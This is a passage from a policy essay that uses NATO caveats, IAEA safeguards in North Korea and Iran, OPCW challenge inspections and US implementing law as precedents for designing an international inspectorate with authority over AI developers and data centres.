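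Other explanations fit the evidence less well. If fear of terrorism made governments more permissive, Spain should have loosened its caveats after the 2004 Madrid bombings killed 191 people, but it kept them tight, while Poland, which had suffered no such attack, kept its caveats loose. Public opinion does not fit well either, since average support for the mission was lower in Poland (21 per cent) than in restrictive Germany (38 per cent). Military culture changes too slowly to explain why Canada went from strict to permissive in 2005.

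Canada's approach changed with its chief of the defence staff. General Ray Henault had drawn a lesson from Somalia, where Canadian soldiers beat a detainee to death, and wanted close control over how troops behaved. His successor, Hillier, let commanders act first and explain afterwards. France loosened its caveats after Nicolas Sarkozy became president in 2007. This part of the theory is weaker because the researchers drew their account of leaders' motives from the same interviews they used to support it, though Henault later confirmed to them that Somalia had influenced him.

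In *NATO in Afghanistan*, Auerswald and Saideman (2014) extended the work to more than 250 interviews and again found that coalition governments restricted their troops differently from presidential and single-party governments. The book also covers the 2011 campaign in Libya.

An AI body would deal with both coalition governments and presidents. A coalition would probably attach more conditions to its cooperation, but those conditions would be stable enough to plan around. A president could promise to carry out every order, but a successor could withdraw that promise on taking office.

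### Do caveats weaken command, or make it dependable?

General John Craddock, NATO's supreme commander until 2009, said caveats increased the risk to every service member in Afghanistan and damaged unity of command. The delays support his view, as does the fact that troops with fewer restrictions ended up in the more dangerous places.

But abolishing caveats would not remove the disagreements behind them. Saideman (2009) argued that caveats reflect profound differences between allies over the use of force. A government that could no longer put its limits in writing might convey them by telephone instead.

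The second view starts from that fact. Under NATO doctrine, a commander must know of any caveats in order to plan, and NATO's procedure for certifying forces from partner countries includes identifying their caveats. More than one senior commander told Saideman and Auerswald that unstated caveats were "insidious". Hillier could work around the Canadian battalion because he knew its limits and had other troops to send.

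No study has compared operations with declared caveats to operations with hidden ones, so the case for declaring them rests on officers' testimony and common sense. Researchers also disagree on what counts as a caveat, as *Conceptualizing caveats for political research* (2018) points out, which makes their findings hard to compare.

The second view is better for flat prohibitions, because a commander can plan around them. A declared duty to consult the national government is much less useful, because the commander learns only that he will have to wait for an answer. The red card is even less predictable, since a government can use it to refuse an order that nobody foresaw, as at Pristina.

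If Craddock's view is right, an AI body should allow as few vetoes of its orders as possible, and none by the states that matter most. But those states are the least likely to join on such terms. A veto would also hurt the body more than it hurts NATO, because if the United States refused to carry out an order to an American developer, no other state could do it instead.

Declared limits are a more realistic aim. A state might agree in advance to make developers cut an agent's network access on request, but refuse to halt training runs or touch military systems. The body's director would then know which orders were worth giving, and the staff could rehearse them with the government and the developer. For anything that still needed approval from the capital, the agreement could set a deadline and treat silence as refusal. Canadian commanders in Kabul sometimes waited 24 hours or more for Ottawa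 to answer. With a one-hour deadline, the director could start helping hospitals disconnect their machines while there was still time.

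## The International Atomic Energy Agency: inspection rights that run through the state

NATO's commanders could count on soldiers whom governments had placed under them, but IAEA inspectors work in nuclear plants where the staff don't take orders from them. The inspectors bring instruments, cameras and seals. They use accounts, measurements and visits, together called "safeguards", to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons.

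### Who does what

The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) obliges members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. Each signs an agreement with the IAEA based on a common model, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (INFCIRC/153, 1972). The five nuclear powers recognised by the treaty have no such duty, though they voluntarily let the agency into some civilian plants. An AI treaty that similarly exempted the leading powers would leave out the United States and China, where most of the inspectors' work would be.

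A plant's operator, often a company, records how much uranium or plutonium arrives, leaves and stays. A national authority collects these records and reports to the agency. Inspectors check the reports by counting fuel assemblies, weighing containers, taking samples and reviewing camera footage. They also check seals, which show whether someone has opened a container but do not keep anyone out.

Inspectors do not run plants and cannot close them. If an operator turns them away, the agency complains to the government, which needs an implementing law to make the operator let inspectors in. In the European Union, the Euratom treaty also gives the European Commission direct powers over operators. The agency also needs the host government's consent for each inspector. In September 2023 Iran used this right of refusal to exclude several experienced inspectors.

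The agency's Director General, Rafael Grossi since 2019, passes the inspectors' findings to the Board of Governors, a body of 35 member states. The Board judges whether a state has kept its agreement. Under the IAEA statute, the agency must also notify the United Nations Security Council of questions that fall within the Council's responsibility for peace and security. The Council may then impose sanctions, authorise force or do nothing.

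### The legal steps after a refusal

| Provision | What the agency may do | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Model agreement, paragraphs 73 and 77 | Seek a special inspection if the state's information is inadequate, including at places outside routine inspections | It must consult the state and needs its agreement to enter the extra places |
| Model agreement, paragraph 18 | The Board can call for action that it considers essential and urgent for verification, even while a dispute is pending | The state has to take the action |
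| Model agreement, paragraph 19 | The Board can find that the agency is unable to verify that no material has gone to weapons, and may report this to the Security Council | The Board decides by vote |
| Statute, Article XII.C | The Board must call on the state to correct any non-compliance it finds, and must report it to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly | Its own penalties are cutting off nuclear assistance, asking for supplied materials back and suspending membership rights |

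Routine inspectors normally go to agreed points in plants that the state has declared. If the agency suspects that something is hidden elsewhere, it can ask for a special inspection. If the state refuses, the Board can declare the inspection essential and urgent, which legally obliges the state to allow it, but inspectors may not force their way in at any stage.

Paragraph 19 is the most useful of these provisions for designing an AI treaty. It allows the Board to make a finding against a state when the agency cannot verify that no uranium has gone to weapons, even without proof that any is missing. A state therefore cannot avoid a finding by hiding evidence. Under a similar rule, an AI body could report a state for keeping inspectors out of a data centre, without having to prove what was running inside.

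### North Korea, 1993

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992. In May it declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from damaged fuel rods, all in 1990. Inspectors took samples at the Yongbyon nuclear complex. Americium builds up in separated plutonium at a known rate, so chemists can work out when the plutonium was separated. The samples pointed to several separations, in 1989, 1990 and 1991, and the plutonium did not match the waste supposedly from the same work. North Korea had probably made more plutonium than it admitted, but the agency could not tell whether the difference was grams or kilograms.

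Two undeclared sites near the complex looked like waste stores that might settle the question. On 9 February 1993 the Director General, Hans Blix, formally requested a special inspection of both. North Korea refused, claiming they were military sites with no nuclear role. The Board then reviewed American satellite photographs, which suggested North Korea had tried to disguise one of the sites. On 25 February the Board declared access essential and urgent and gave North Korea a month to allow it.

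On 12 March North Korea gave the three months' notice that the NPT requires for withdrawal. It complained of a joint military exercise by the United States and South Korea, and accused the agency of serving Washington. On 1 April, 51 days after Blix's request, the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council. The Council adopted Resolution 825 on 11 May, with China and Pakistan abstaining. The resolution called on North Korea to stay in the treaty and admit the inspectors, but imposed no sanctions.

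Talks with the United States led North Korea to suspend its withdrawal on 11 June, a day before it would have taken effect, but the two sites stayed closed. In 1994 North Korea unloaded the fuel from its reactor in a way that destroyed much of the evidence of how it had run the reactor. The Board cut off technical aid other than medical projects, and North Korea responded by leaving the agency. Withdrawing aid has little effect on a government that is willing to do without it.

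### What the Additional Protocol adds

Iraq had built a secret weapons programme while inspectors were visiting its declared sites. According to the IAEA, the discovery of that programme and the events in North Korea showed that inspectors also had to look for material and activities that states had not declared. Some of the resulting changes needed new legal authority, so in May 1997 the IAEA's Board approved a model Additional Protocol, which states can add to their safeguards agreements.

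A state that accepts the Additional Protocol must declare much more, including uranium mines, factories that make centrifuge parts and some research that uses no nuclear material. Centrifuges enrich uranium, raising the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Inspectors can seek access to more places, usually at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice if they are already on the site. They can also wipe surfaces to check for traces of undeclared work. The state may use managed access to shield commercial secrets and other sensitive information, as long as inspectors can still get an answer to their question.

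The Additional Protocol makes nuclear work harder to hide, but it does not let inspectors enter against a government's will, and states can decline to join it. Iran signed it in 2003 but never brought it into force. Iran applied the protocol provisionally for two periods and stopped in February 2021. It also stopped giving the agency early designs of new plants, which the agency says it could not lawfully do.

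### Iran: from the strikes to the suspension

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance because Iran had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities at several places. A Reuters report carried by MyJoyOnline gave the vote as 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions. The Board delayed its report to the Security Council to give Iran a chance to comply.

Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. Inspectors stopped work when the attacks began, and by the end of the month the agency had decided to withdraw them all for their safety. Iran had refused them nothing in connection with the war until 2 July, when its president signed a law suspending cooperation, as Grossi recounted in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Grossi replied that a state cannot suspend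 its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

The strikes also led the agency to cancel an inspection of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, planned for June 2025. A year later, the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was.

### The attempts to restore access

Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement in Cairo on 9 September 2025 that set out procedures for inspecting all of Iran's declared facilities, including the bombed ones. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, the agency reported in November that Iran had taken no steps to carry out the agreement. But inspectors did return to many undamaged facilities that autumn, as Grossi told the Board on 19 November (IAEA, 2025). On 20 November the Board asked for full information on Iran's uranium, and Iran formally ended the Cairo agreement the same day.

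In January 2026 the agency warned Iran that, without reports and access, it could not conclude that Iran had diverted no material. Iran answered that attacks and threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February, and inspectors stopped work for a second time. They next entered a facility on 1 June, when they began a three-day visit to the Bushehr power plant.

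A better chance came on 17 June, when Donald Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum on ending the war. Under the final agreement they planned, Iran would dilute its enriched uranium on its own territory under the agency's supervision. A week later Grossi said that inspections would go ahead, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July. Iran's deputy foreign minister said on 19 July that the United States had stopped meeting its commitments and that Iran was responding in kind. According to a condensed text of Grossi's November report on the Iranian news site Tabnak (2026), inspectors failed to get into a research reactor in Tehran and a laboratory despite repeated notices. The agency already had a legal right to inspect, but its best prospect of doing so depended on an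 agreement that either president could end.

### The return of sanctions and the referral

The Security Council lifted its sanctions on Iran as part of a 2015 nuclear deal. Under Resolution 2231, a party to the deal could complain of a serious breach, and the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could then bring the sanctions back by vetoing continued relief, but none could veto their return. Diplomats call this "snapback".

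Britain, France and Germany made such a complaint on 28 August 2025. They offered more time if Iran resumed cooperation with the agency, addressed concerns about its uranium and negotiated seriously. One speaker at the Council's September meeting said Iran had not yet taken those steps, according to the United Nations record. The Council did not adopt a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted, and they returned on 28 September. Russia and China said the procedure was invalid. Sanctions depend on governments to enforce them, so a dispute over whether they are in force weakens them.

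Snapback avoided the usual deadlock because the Council's members had agreed on the penalty ten years before they needed it. States could write a similar rule into an AI treaty, so that a great power could not use its veto to protect a government that refused inspection. But the rule governs only the penalty, not inspectors' access. Iran had warned that the return of sanctions would end the Cairo agreement, and inspectors did not return to the bombed sites.

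The Board had still not sent its finding to the Security Council. The four Western governments behind the resolutions later acknowledged that the statute made this report mandatory. In the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), they said the Board had put it off at its meetings in June, September and November 2025 and in March and June 2026. They defended the delay as patience but conceded that it had not improved Iran's cooperation.

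On 9 September 2026, 454 days after finding Iran non-compliant, the Board voted to report it to the UN Security Council, by 23 to 3 with 8 abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against, as Al-Monitor (2026) reported. North Korea's case had reached the Council on the same day that the Board found non-compliance. The FDD's *IAEA Refers Iran’s Nuclear File to UN Security Council* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank that favours pressure on Iran, says Russia and China were unlikely to support new penalties.

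Grossi told the Council on 27 October that Iran was legally obliged to grant access, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). The Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026) reported that in mid-November Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, ruled out visits to the damaged sites until the war had ended permanently and Iran's conditions had been met.

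### What inspectors can see now

Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities and one smaller location. Inspectors entered none of them between the Board's meetings in June and September 2026. They then carried out routine inspections at Bushehr in September and October, the only inspections of the quarter (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

The IAEA estimated that Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium on 13 June 2025. Of this, 440.9 kg was enriched to 60 per cent, which needs little further enrichment to reach the roughly 90 per cent used in weapons. By the agency's measure, that would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Inspectors had verified nearly all of the stockpile before the war, but the agency can no longer give its size, composition or location.

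The agency relies largely on commercial satellite images to monitor the bombed sites. In February 2026 these showed regular traffic near the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, but such images cannot show whether containers have been removed. Grossi said in October that he saw no sign of Iran repairing or rebuilding the damaged facilities, but this does not account for the uranium.

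Iran has a serious objection to letting inspectors back. Two countries bombed facilities that the agency was monitoring, and they could learn from an inspection report what had survived. Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's nuclear programme, argued that the agency cannot demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). The agency acknowledged that the attacks had created "an unprecedented situation", as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Grossi has offered to consider Iran's safety and security concerns and proposed that inspectors return gradually.

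This objection explains the closure of the damaged sites better than the closure of the others. The attacks of June 2025 left thirteen facilities undamaged, three of them units at Bushehr. Iran has also kept inspectors out of the other ten, although it admitted them to many undamaged facilities in autumn 2025. It may fear further attacks on these ten too, or it may be withholding access to trade it in negotiations.

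### Detecting a refusal and overcoming it

The agency easily detected both refusals. It knew within days that North Korea would not open the two sites, and it has told the Board which Iranian facilities its inspectors cannot enter. In both cases the Board agreed that the state was in breach. To overcome the refusals, the agency could only ask again, withdraw its own help and refer the matter to governments that disagreed about what to do.

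A refusal is also much easier to detect than what it conceals. The agency has found that it cannot tell whether Iran diverted its uranium to weapons. A government with nothing to hide might refuse inspections because it fears attack, and a government building a bomb could give the same reason.

A long refusal also makes later detection harder. Inspectors follow nuclear material through an unbroken series of records, seals and camera images, and in Iran they have lacked that series for the highly enriched uranium for about 18 months. If they returned, they would have to find the containers, measure them and reconstruct what had happened in between. An AI inspectorate would face a worse version of this problem, because model weights can be copied without moving the original. Inspectors shut out for a month could find every file in place and still not know whether somebody had copied it.

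### Can detection work on its own?

Defenders of safeguards can reply that inspectors were never meant to overpower a state. Paragraph 28 of the model agreement says their purpose is to detect diversion in time and to deter it through the risk of early detection. A government thinking of building a bomb in secret has to expect that inspectors will notice before it finishes and that other countries will have time to respond.

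The North Korean case supports part of this argument. The agency's discovery helped bring the United States into negotiations, and North Korea froze its plutonium production at Yongbyon under a deal in October 1994. Inspectors monitored the freeze for eight years, which they could not have achieved on their own authority. But the deal postponed the special inspection, which never took place. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002, announced its final withdrawal from the NPT the following month and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

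It is impossible to count how many other governments safeguards have deterred. By 2022 the Board had found only six countries in non-compliance, which could be because the risk of detection put governments off or because most never wanted a bomb. A leader who gave up a secret programme for fear of inspectors would have little reason to admit it.

Detection can prompt others to act, but the agency does not control what they do. *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* (Alvira, 2026) seems to treat the Board's finding of June 2025 as the start of an escalation that ended in airstrikes. Israel attacked one day after the vote, so it must have prepared the operation earlier, and the timing does not prove that the finding caused the attack. The strikes badly damaged the country's enrichment plants and left the agency knowing far less about Iran's uranium. If other governments conclude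 that inspection helps an attacker choose targets, they will be less willing to let inspectors in.

Deterrence by detection also requires time between discovery and harm. A state that diverts enriched uranium still has to process it and build a weapon, which gives other governments a chance to apply pressure. The same approach could work for an AI training run that takes months in a large data centre, but it would do little against AI agents that spread within hours.

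## The Chemical Weapons Convention: inspecting private companies under national law

An AI inspectorate would spend most of its time in private companies. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a close precedent because its international inspectors already visit commercial plants. The treaty took effect in 1997 and has 193 members. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, checks that they comply.

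The negotiators could not ban every chemical that can go into a weapon. Ink makers, for example, use thiodiglycol, which is one chemical step away from mustard gas. Inspectors therefore have to check what ordinary factories make and where it goes. By June 2014, they had visited over 2,000 of the more than 5,000 industrial sites that governments had declared, according to the American Chemical Society. Chemical companies, like AI developers, worry about losing trade secrets to competitors.

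Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) want an AI inspectorate modelled on the OPCW, but in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* they also describe the limits of the comparison. A chemist can test for sarin, a nerve agent with no civilian use. But the same computers can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so an AI inspector would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous. International inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The chemical inspection rules of 1997 still largely work, whereas AI rules would need constant revision.

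### A routine inspection

The treaty sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents and other substances with few peaceful uses, and Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in large quantities. Companies that handle listed chemicals above set amounts report to their own government, which passes the information to the OPCW. Many plants making other organic chemicals must report too.

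Every member has a national authority, the office that deals with the OPCW. In the United States this is the State Department, but the Commerce Department handles visits to commercial plants. Under US federal regulations (eCFR), the OPCW gives the national authority at least 120 hours' notice before inspecting a Schedule 3 plant. The national authority then has six hours to notify the owner in writing, or longer if it cannot meet that deadline.

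The Department of Commerce sends an advance team to the area, helps the company prepare if asked, and escorts the inspectors throughout. Plant managers brief the inspectors for up to three hours. The inspectors then tour the site, compare its records with the declaration and may ask for samples. They have 24 hours to inspect a Schedule 3 plant. Under the rules of Commerce's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, inspectors at a Schedule 1 plant check that the declared quantities are correct and that nobody has diverted the chemical to another use.

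The escorts have considerable power over what the inspectors see. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rules (2012 edition) let the American team leader decide whether a request to see a building, item or record is reasonable. Inspectors may not receive export-controlled technology without the government's permission. In India, too, escorts must protect the company's confidential information and clear up the inspectors' doubts, according to the National Authority's *Chemical Industry Inspections*.

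An AI developer would probably prefer this arrangement to dealing with foreign inspectors alone, because it could take a dispute to officials who answer to its own country's courts. But those officials might favour the company, especially if their government regards it as a national asset.

### The challenge inspection, hour by hour

Routine inspections cover only places that governments have declared. If one member suspects another of hiding something, it can demand a challenge inspection of any place on the other's territory, including a company's premises. A state initiates these inspections, whereas the IAEA initiates special inspections itself when it has doubts.

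Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, a state that wants a challenge inspection of another state sends its request to the OPCW's Director-General and to the Executive Council, a body of 41 member states. The Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection if it finds the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Stopping it takes the votes of three-quarters of all Council members, or 31, so an abstention helps the inspection go ahead. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. *Article III* of the AI treaty draft in If Anyone Builds It would instead require a council majority to approve each challenge inspection.

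The deadlines below come from the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*. Unless the table gives another starting point, each deadline runs from the inspectors' arrival at the airport or port where they enter the country.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| At least 12 hours before arrival | The Director-General sends the accused state the request and the location of the site |
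| Within 12 hours | The state starts recording the vehicles that leave the site |
| Within 24 hours | The state accepts the boundary that the accuser drew around the site, or proposes a wider one |
| Within 36 hours | The state brings the inspectors to the boundary, where they watch the exits and may take air and soil samples |
| Up to 72 hours after they reach the boundary | The two sides negotiate over the boundary, and if they fail to agree the state's wider one applies |
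| Within 108 hours | The state gives the inspectors access inside the boundary that the accuser drew |
| Up to 84 hours after access begins | The inspectors work on the site, and may stay longer only if the state agrees |

Inspectors get access faster at sites the state has already declared. At a declared commercial plant, they must reach the boundary within 24 hours and can enter after a briefing of up to three hours.

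At an undeclared site, a government can keep the inspectors outside for five days after it learns where they want to go. Chemists may still find residues in drains and on walls after that. AI inspectors would have less to find, because staff could delete files or send them elsewhere within hours. The OPCW's watch on the exits would not help much, because it covers vehicles but exempts people and their private cars from inspection as they leave. An employee could walk out with a model's weights on a portable drive.

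The inspectors send a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to their office. The Council later decides whether the accused state broke the treaty and whether the accusing state abused its right to request an inspection. If it finds abuse, it considers making the accusing state pay some of the cost.

### Managed access

As under the IAEA's Additional Protocol, a state can use managed access to shield its secrets. It may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers or, in exceptional cases, admit only one inspector to part of a site. It can have inspectors choose a certain number of buildings at random and enter only those. It can also limit the analysis of a sample to whether it contains a listed chemical, so inspectors do not learn the rest of a company's recipe.

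If a state hides something from inspectors, it must make every reasonable effort to show that what it has hidden is unrelated to the suspected breach, for example by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look in from the doorway. The Chemical Weapons Convention also forbids a state from using secrecy to conceal a breach.

Some of these methods would work for AI. Inspectors could pick servers at random, or run an agreed program on the developer's own machines that reported only whether a training run had exceeded a limit. Logging off the computers would not work, because AI inspectors mostly need the information on them, while chemical inspectors can still take samples from the pipes.

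### Why nobody has asked for one

No state had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, 28 years after the treaty took effect, according to OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). No state had requested an investigation of alleged use, the treaty's other formal procedure, either.

The OPCW says that negotiators designed these procedures for a different political environment, and that members now ask for missions tailored to each case. It has sent such missions to Syria, Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. This explanation fits cases like the 2018 nerve-agent attack in Salisbury well, because the British government wanted the inspectors there, but it is less convincing where a government wants to keep them out.

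Andersson Sundén and colleagues give a different reason, which is that states do not use challenge inspections against a violator backed by a great power. They propose that unusual computing activity trigger AI inspections automatically, so that no state has to make the accusation. But a great power has only one of the Council's 41 votes and could not stop a challenge inspection on its own. It could block action afterwards, as Russia did for Syria in the Security Council. An accuser might therefore complete the whole procedure and get only a report.

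The accuser also takes risks. It has to hand over information supporting its suspicion, which may reveal how its spies got that information. If the accused cleans the site in five days, the inspectors may find nothing, and the accused will claim that they cleared its name. The accused may then demand an inspection of the accuser.

Even governments that publicly accuse another member tend to choose other procedures. In November 2026 the United Kingdom accused Russia of using riot-control agents in battle in Ukraine and called on the OPCW to identify those responsible (Department for Energy Security & Net Zero, *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*).

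*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested a challenge inspection in April 2018 instead of bombing Syria after the chemical attack in Douma. OPCW investigators were already travelling to Syria under a separate arrangement when the missiles struck. They reached Douma a week later, after security delays. A challenge inspection would have given them a stronger right of entry, but they would still have depended on Syrian and Russian forces to reach the site safely.

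The right may also deter breaches even if nobody uses it, but nobody can measure that effect, and the same is true of nuclear safeguards. Some officials and analysts, however, have long worried that the right loses credibility if it is never used.

The OPCW could not be sure of meeting its deadlines. By the end of May 2025, 51 of its 193 members had not named an airport or port where inspectors could enter, and 107 had not told it which radio frequencies inspectors could use. These gaps would slow an inspection, but they probably don't explain why no state has asked for one.

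### How the United States kept control

An American chemical company must admit inspectors under the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998*. The act lets the government require private companies to make declarations and open their sites, according to the Department of Commerce's *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations*.

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and protects businesses as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the Supreme Court held that federal safety inspectors generally need a warrant if an owner turns them away. The 1998 law, codified in the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, follows the same approach. The government must first ask the owner for consent, and the owner can refuse "for any reason or no reason". If the owner refuses, the government asks a judge for a warrant, normally without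 the company present.

For a routine inspection, the government needs an administrative warrant, which does not require evidence of wrongdoing. It has to show that the treaty covers the plant, that the OPCW chose the plant by the proper procedure, and that the visit stays within certain limits. Most plants, for example, do not have to accept more than one routine inspection a year. If the government shows this, the judge must issue the warrant promptly.

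In the United States, a challenge inspection requires a criminal search warrant. The government must show probable cause to believe that someone has broken the 1998 law, and must describe what it wants to search and seize. Under the treaty, the accusing state has to provide only its concern and the information behind it. A foreign government's suspicion could therefore be enough to start an inspection under the treaty but too weak to get a warrant. The treaty partly allows for this by letting a state take account of its constitutional limits on searches, but the state must then offer some other way to resolve the concern.

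Wilfully blocking or delaying an authorised inspection is an offence. The U.S. Code sets a civil penalty of up to $25,000, before adjustments for inflation, and counts each day as a separate violation. Someone who knowingly obstructs an inspection can also go to prison for up to a year, and a federal court can order the company to comply. A large AI developer could pay $25,000 a day, or about $9 million a year, indefinitely, so the prison sentence and the court order would matter more. The AI Kill Switch Act's maximum penalty is 800 times higher.

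Congress also barred inspectors from examining financial, pricing, personnel or research data unless the treaty requires it. They cannot send samples to a laboratory outside the United States. Officials and OPCW staff who disclose protected information face up to five years in prison.

### The President's power to refuse

The act's most contested provision lets the President deny a request to inspect any American facility after determining that the inspection "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States". The power covers both routine and challenge inspections, and the provision does not include court review.

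Critics object that letting the President refuse an inspection defeats the treaty. Each member has promised to admit challenge inspections, and managed access already lets it protect military secrets once the inspectors arrive. The treaty also forbids reservations to its main articles, so the United States could not have exempted itself from this duty when it joined. A President who refused an inspection would therefore break the treaty, even though US law allows the refusal. Other governments could pass the same law, which would be most useful to those with something to hide.

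Defenders of such protections usually reply that the United States would not have ratified the treaty without them. Ratification needed a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and opponents warned that foreign inspectors would search American businesses without warrants and steal their secrets. In April 1997 the Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26, with 28 conditions. The treaty would have been much weaker without the United States, which held the world's second-largest declared stock of chemical weapons.

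This reply is persuasive on warrants and samples, which the Senate's conditions covered. It is weaker on the President's power to refuse, because Congress passed the act in October 1998, 18 months after the United States ratified the convention. A defender can still say that the act itself needed votes, and that without it the government could not have forced any company to admit inspectors.

The Commerce Department's rules on challenge inspections date from 30 December 1999, 32 months after the treaty took effect (Code of Federal Regulations, *Clarification procedures; challenge inspection requests pursuant to Article IX of the Convention*, 1999). An AI treaty that gave its members as long to prepare could be out of date before the first inspection.

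No state has demanded a challenge inspection, so no President has had to decide whether to block one. A government can also hold inspectors back by not paying its share of their budget. By October 2026 the United States had paid only 20 per cent of its €17 million contribution for the year, according to The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026). The OPCW was missing a quarter of its budget, and its new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, announced that it would pause operational activities in December.

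### Decisions that bind a state but not its companies

Without an implementing law, a company may be free to ignore an international decision that binds its government. Two American cases explain why.

José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, was on death row in Texas for murder. The police had never told him that he could contact his consulate, though a treaty required them to. In 2004 the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, ruled that the United States had to review his case and those of 50 other Mexicans. President George W. Bush told state courts to comply, but Texas refused.

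In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court sided with Texas by six votes to three. It accepted that international law required the United States to obey the International Court of Justice's ruling. But it read the US commitment in the UN Charter to comply with such rulings as a promise that Congress still had to turn into law, which the President could not do alone. Texas executed Medellín that August.

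Similarly, a President might be unable to make a developer open its data centre to inspectors unless Congress had acted.

*NRDC v. EPA* (2006) concerned decisions that governments make after a treaty is in force. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, required rich countries to stop making the pesticide methyl bromide by 2005, but let them make exceptions for farmers with no workable alternative. At later meetings, the members decided how much each country could produce for these exceptions and said that users should draw on existing stocks first. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued the US Environmental Protection Agency for allowing more new production than those decisions permitted.

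The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected the claim. Although Congress had told the agency to act consistently with the Protocol, the court held that later decisions by the Protocol's members were political commitments between governments, not American law. The judges added that treating those decisions as binding law would have raised a serious constitutional problem, because neither Congress nor the Senate had approved them.

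This is a bigger problem for AI than the *Medellín* ruling, which Congress can address with one statute. An AI treaty would probably let a council of states decide which systems it covered, and the council would have to update that decision often. Each update might bind the United States without binding any American developer.

Other countries have different rules on when treaties take effect in domestic law. The Dutch constitution lets some treaty provisions, and some decisions of international organisations, bind people directly once the government has published them. In Britain, Parliament normally has to pass a law first. An inspection body would therefore need to know how its demands become law in every country with a large developer or data centre.

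### What an AI statute would need

In the simplest design, the statute would require a national authority to turn any valid demand from an inspector into its own order within a fixed time, perhaps six hours. The developer would have to obey that order, but the inspector's demand would have no direct force over it. The table compares other parts of the 1998 act with what an AI version would need.

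| Subject | The 1998 act | An AI statute |
|---|---|---|
| Who must give access | Whoever owns, runs or occupies the plant | The developer, and any data-centre company whose machines it rents |
| What inspectors may examine | Anything relevant on the premises, but normally not research data | Training records, safety tests and operating logs, much of which is research data |
| If the company refuses | A judge issues a warrant, on probable cause for a challenge inspection | A judge available at any hour, and a clear statement of the evidence needed |
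| If it still refuses | Fines of up to $25,000 a day, a year in prison, a court order | Fines in proportion to revenue, and a court order within hours |
| If secrets leak | Prison for the person responsible | The same, with strict limits on copying model weights |

Besides giving inspectors the right to enter a data centre, the statute would have to make the developer's staff log in, run the tests that inspectors ask for and preserve records from the moment the demand arrives. Without credentials, an inspector would see only rows of machines. An AI law could also copy the provisions in Australia's chemical weapons law (Australian Government, 1994) for warrants by telephone, for help and force in carrying them out, and for compensation if officials damage electronic equipment.

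Congress could deal with *NRDC v. EPA* by directing a national agency either to put the council's updates into its own regulations by a deadline or to explain publicly why it would not. The rules would then be American law, made by an agency that Congress controls, and a developer could challenge them in an American court.

Congress would almost certainly also insist on a national security exception. It could make the exception narrower than the 1998 version by requiring the President to give the inspectors written reasons within a day and offer them another way to settle their question, such as a test by cleared American officials. A President could still use the exception to protect a favoured company, but other governments would at least know about the refusal and the stated reasons.

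## Iraq, 1991 to 2003: inspectors with binding orders and force behind them

From 1991 to 2003, Saddam Hussein had no legal right to turn weapons inspectors away from any site in Iraq, including his own palaces, whereas an American president can turn chemical weapons inspectors away from a factory. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned*, the inspectors' own history of their work, calls the Iraqi arrangement unique.

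### What the Security Council granted

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and a US-led coalition drove its army out early the next year. In April 1991 the UN Security Council's *Resolution 687* set the terms of the ceasefire. Acting under Chapter VII, the Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its material for nuclear weapons and all ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. The ceasefire took formal effect only when Iraq accepted these terms. The ban on Iraqi exports, chiefly oil, would last until the Council agreed that Iraq had disarmed.

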